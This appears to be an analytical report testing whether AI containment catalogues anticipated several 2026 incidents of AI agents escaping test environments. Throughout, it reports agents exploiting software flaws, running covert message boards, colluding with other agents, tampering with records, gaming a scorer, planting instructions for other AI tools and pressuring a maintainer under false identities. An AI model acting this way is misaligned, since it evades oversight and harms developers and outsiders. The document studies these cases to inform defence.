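| Incident | Route | Closest entry | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Agents got past controls through software flaws | Flaws in software | Listed |
| Hugging Face | Agents passed messages through a shared internal service | Storage channels | Different target: another contained agent |
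| Hugging Face | Agents altered records of their own work | Tampering with tests or monitoring | Listed |
| Hugging Face | Agents talked other agents into continuing | Social engineering | Different target: AI agents |
| Hugging Face | Hundreds of separately contained agents divided up the work | None | Not listed |
| Irregular (all three developers) | Models used a connection that should have been closed | User error | Mentioned only in passing |
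| Irregular (Anthropic) | A model published software with a hidden trap | Technology with a hidden trap | Different target: strangers |
| AISI | An agent used false identities to put pressure on an outsider | Messages to people outside the team | Listed |
| AISI | An agent planted instructions for other people's AI tools | Social engineering | Different target: AI tools |
| AISI | An agent left messages that later agents used | Storage channels | Different target: another agent |

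Three of the ten routes match an entry outright. Five belong to a listed class but have a different target, one is mentioned only in passing, and one is missing. The lists therefore covered 30 per cent of the routes if only outright matches count, and 90 per cent if the partial matches and the passing mention are included. Dividing the incidents into different rows would change these figures.

The shared service in the Hugging Face incident supplied agents with software packages. OpenAI (2026) reports that the agents first built their message board using access it had given them, without exploiting any flaw. One agent could write something that another could read, which is all a storage channel requires. An analyst using Kemmerer's matrix could have found the channel if they had included the service as a row. The later lists mostly cover an AI signalling to people or to the outside world,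 so their readers had less reason to look for messages between two test environments.

The outsider in AISI's case was the maintainer of a public software project, who decides which changes go into it. The maintainer refused the code. Babcock and colleagues had already listed messages to outsiders as a route.

None of the accounts describes an agent persuading its own keepers to release it, the only route that appears on all four lists of attacks. This is weak evidence that persuasion poses little danger, because the agents worked largely on their own and had few chances to argue with their keepers. During the Hugging Face incident, one agent proposed writing to a dataset's owner to ask for access, but another rejected the idea as social engineering.

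### Evaluators who left the way open

At the evaluation company Irregular, the models did not have to get past any barrier to reach the internet. Three developers disclosed such cases, but all of them involved Irregular, so they are not three independent pieces of evidence.

The accounts also differ on what went wrong. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes the internet access as unintentional. A source told Axios that the test environment had internet access so that the evaluations would be realistic, but that the companies had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards. Anthropic blames a misunderstanding and writes that neither side knew about the open connection.

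Babcock and colleagues warned in a caption that user error can negate most defences, and they worried that a researcher might break something important to security to get around an inconvenient restriction. But they derived their escape routes from the AI's abilities, and using an open connection takes hardly any ability. None of the four lists of attacks includes keepers leaving the box open without prompting from the AI.

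*Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* addresses this better because it draws on research into industrial accidents. It examined 92 incidents in a public database of AI failures and found some degree of malicious intent in only 8. The 92 included AI failures of every kind, so they don't show how common accidents are among escapes. The paper also describes "practical drift", in which everyday practice gradually departs from written procedure. AISI reports something similar about its own risk assessment. It had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as the models improved.

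A team can find an open connection without listing any attacks by trying to reach the internet from inside the container before each test. This partly checks that the container has no unexpected channels. Anthropic writes that carefully validating all internet paths would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

Anthropic had told its models that they were in a simulation without internet access, and for most of each run they treated the real systems they found as part of the exercise. Unlike the AI that Chalmers had imagined keeping in a simulated world, these models were acting in the real world and mistook it for a simulation. One of them considered that it might be on the real internet, but then wrongly concluded again that it was in a simulation.

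Anthropic thinks its models would probably not have gone onto the internet at all if the instructions had clearly explained which systems were in scope. This complicates the advice from Babcock and colleagues to withhold details of the containment from the AI. Withholding them makes sense when an AI is trying to escape, but an AI that is trying to follow instructions needs to know which systems are off limits.

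### Agents that worked together

Cooperation between agents is the most likely omission from the catalogues. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the Hugging Face incident for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack. Of the 533 agents active at its height, over 90 per cent joined quickly.

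Armstrong came closest to anticipating this with his committee of AI copies, but he assumed developers would connect the copies deliberately. His idea of checking one oracle against others works only if the oracles cannot communicate, and the July incident shows how hard that can be to ensure.

By cooperating, the agents did things that one agent of similar ability probably could not have done. Wijk and colleagues describe agents that ran experiments likely to ruin their own chances of passing the test, because the results would help the others. Cooperation also weakens any defence that relies on resetting the system, such as Yampolskiy's protocol, because a reset erases what one agent has learned but not the notes it has left for others.

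In something like a reset, OpenAI took the service offline on 5 July and rebuilt it, which also erased the message board. The rebuild didn't prevent agents from making another board, and by 8 July they had started one through a different feature of the same service. These agents ran on a model that OpenAI had trained while the first board was in use, and OpenAI thinks that training had reinforced improvised communication. If so, part of the problem was in the model, and rebuilding the service could not remove it.

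The agents were still far from united. They got in each other's way, some refused to take part, and a few took destructive action to stop a transfer of private data.

It is debatable whether cooperation belongs on a list of escape routes. Every agent still needed a way out, and both the software flaws and the shared service fit listed classes. Cooperation is more like intelligence, in that it makes an attacker better at using whatever routes exist. On that reading, the omission is in the threat model, which is also where OpenAI draws its main security lesson. It warns that agents can combine weaknesses into a path that may not be apparent to someone who assesses each weakness separately. A team that works through a catalogue one entry at a time could miss such a path.

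### A test score as the motive

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to pass a test. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents' main motive was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. Many of the tasks may have been impossible. Before the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks (22 per cent) had never been solved by any OpenAI model, but these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

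Most of the agents had already obtained the answer by cheating, but kept going because they believed the scorer would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's scorer did not check this, so the attack did not improve their scores. In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026), the security writer Bruce Schneier calls this kind of conduct "genie behavior", a name that suggests a spirit granting a wish in a way nobody wanted.

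The incidents partly support the thesis about AI motives that Babcock and colleagues relied on. Some agents began collecting access and credentials because these might be useful to the group, which fits the prediction that an AI will acquire resources whatever its goal. The prediction that an AI will copy itself has less support, at least in Anthropic's cases, where none of the models copied itself out.

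The tampering also differed in purpose from what Babcock and colleagues feared, which was tampering to make an unsafe AI look safe. OpenAI found little evidence that agents were trying to deceive people rather than the automatic scorer. It also says none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its scorers and monitors receive. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had successfully falsified part of about 7 per cent of the transcripts the researchers examined, though always on a small scale. The log and transcript findings may differ because they concern different copies of the records.

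The motive was familiar before 2026. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* describes a learning system that gets impossibly high scores by hacking its environment. It treats this as a failure to specify what people want, so a reader looking only for escape routes might have missed the example.

The same software flaw will let out an AI whether it is trying to escape or to get a better score, so the motive does not change the list of routes. It does affect the defences. A monitor that looks for plans to escape may miss an agent that writes only about its assigned task. Developers who understand the motive can also try to weaken it, and OpenAI is now training its models to stop or ask for help when a task is impossible. This training will not be enough by itself. AISI found that near-impossible tasks partly explained its own incident, but some of its agents misbehaved even when they had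 the instructions needed to solve the task properly.

### How much do the matches prove?

Broad classes will fit almost any incident in hindsight. "Flaws in software" covers most ways of breaking into a computer, and "social engineering" covers most ways of using a person. A list of these two classes is close to complete by definition, but it tells a defender very little.

A fairer test would use engineers who don't know what the agents did. Researchers could give them all a description of OpenAI's test environment as it was in June 2026, give half of them the 2017 guidelines as well, and count how many in each group identified the shared service as a way for agents to communicate or reach the internet. The guidelines would deserve more credit for helping engineers identify the service in this test than for having a category that fits it in hindsight.

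The sample is also small, and it includes only incidents that organisations found and chose to disclose. Irregular has not said how many incidents it had in total, according to The Record. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more cases of misbehaviour by AI agents across the major companies. Anthropic found its three incidents only by reviewing old test runs, and neither of the first two affected organisations it reached had noticed anything.

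Software routes are probably overrepresented because these were hacking tests. An AI that advised executives would have more opportunity to persuade people and less reason to look for flaws in a server.

The incidents do not provide a usable rate of escape either. AISI found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8 per cent. Nine of the ten were among the 43 runs with Mythos 5, a rate of about 21 per cent for that model. Anthropic found incidents in six of 141,006 runs, or about 1 in 23,500. These rates are not directly comparable, because AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access, while most of Anthropic's environments were supposed to be sealed. AISI's 19 recorded actions also came mainly from one agent's sustained effort, so they are closer to one long incident than to 19 separate ones.

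In their independent investigation, Wijk and colleagues spent only six days at OpenAI and concentrated on the week from 7 to 13 July. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but Wijk and colleagues write that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except what they note in the text.

### Listed, but not defended

The catalogues had listed software flaws for years, and OpenAI had controls against them. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. One of its teams saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm, and responders traced it to agents that were using the shared service as a message board. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop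 the test.

Babcock and colleagues had feared that developers would disregard alarms. By 2026 OpenAI also had something close to their semantic tripwire, monitors that search a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but it had not switched them on for these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That estimate may be too favourable, because OpenAI improved the monitors after it knew what to look for.

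None of the accounts that OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI posted on their websites cites a containment catalogue, though AISI refers to its own sandboxing guidelines. OpenAI's technical report has no bibliography. OpenAI's new measures include several independent layers of defence and more tripwires, both of which Babcock and colleagues recommended in 2017. But Babcock and colleagues took much of their advice from ordinary computer security, and OpenAI's engineers could have done the same. The incidents are therefore not evidence of how well teams do with a containment catalogue, because no account describes a team using one.
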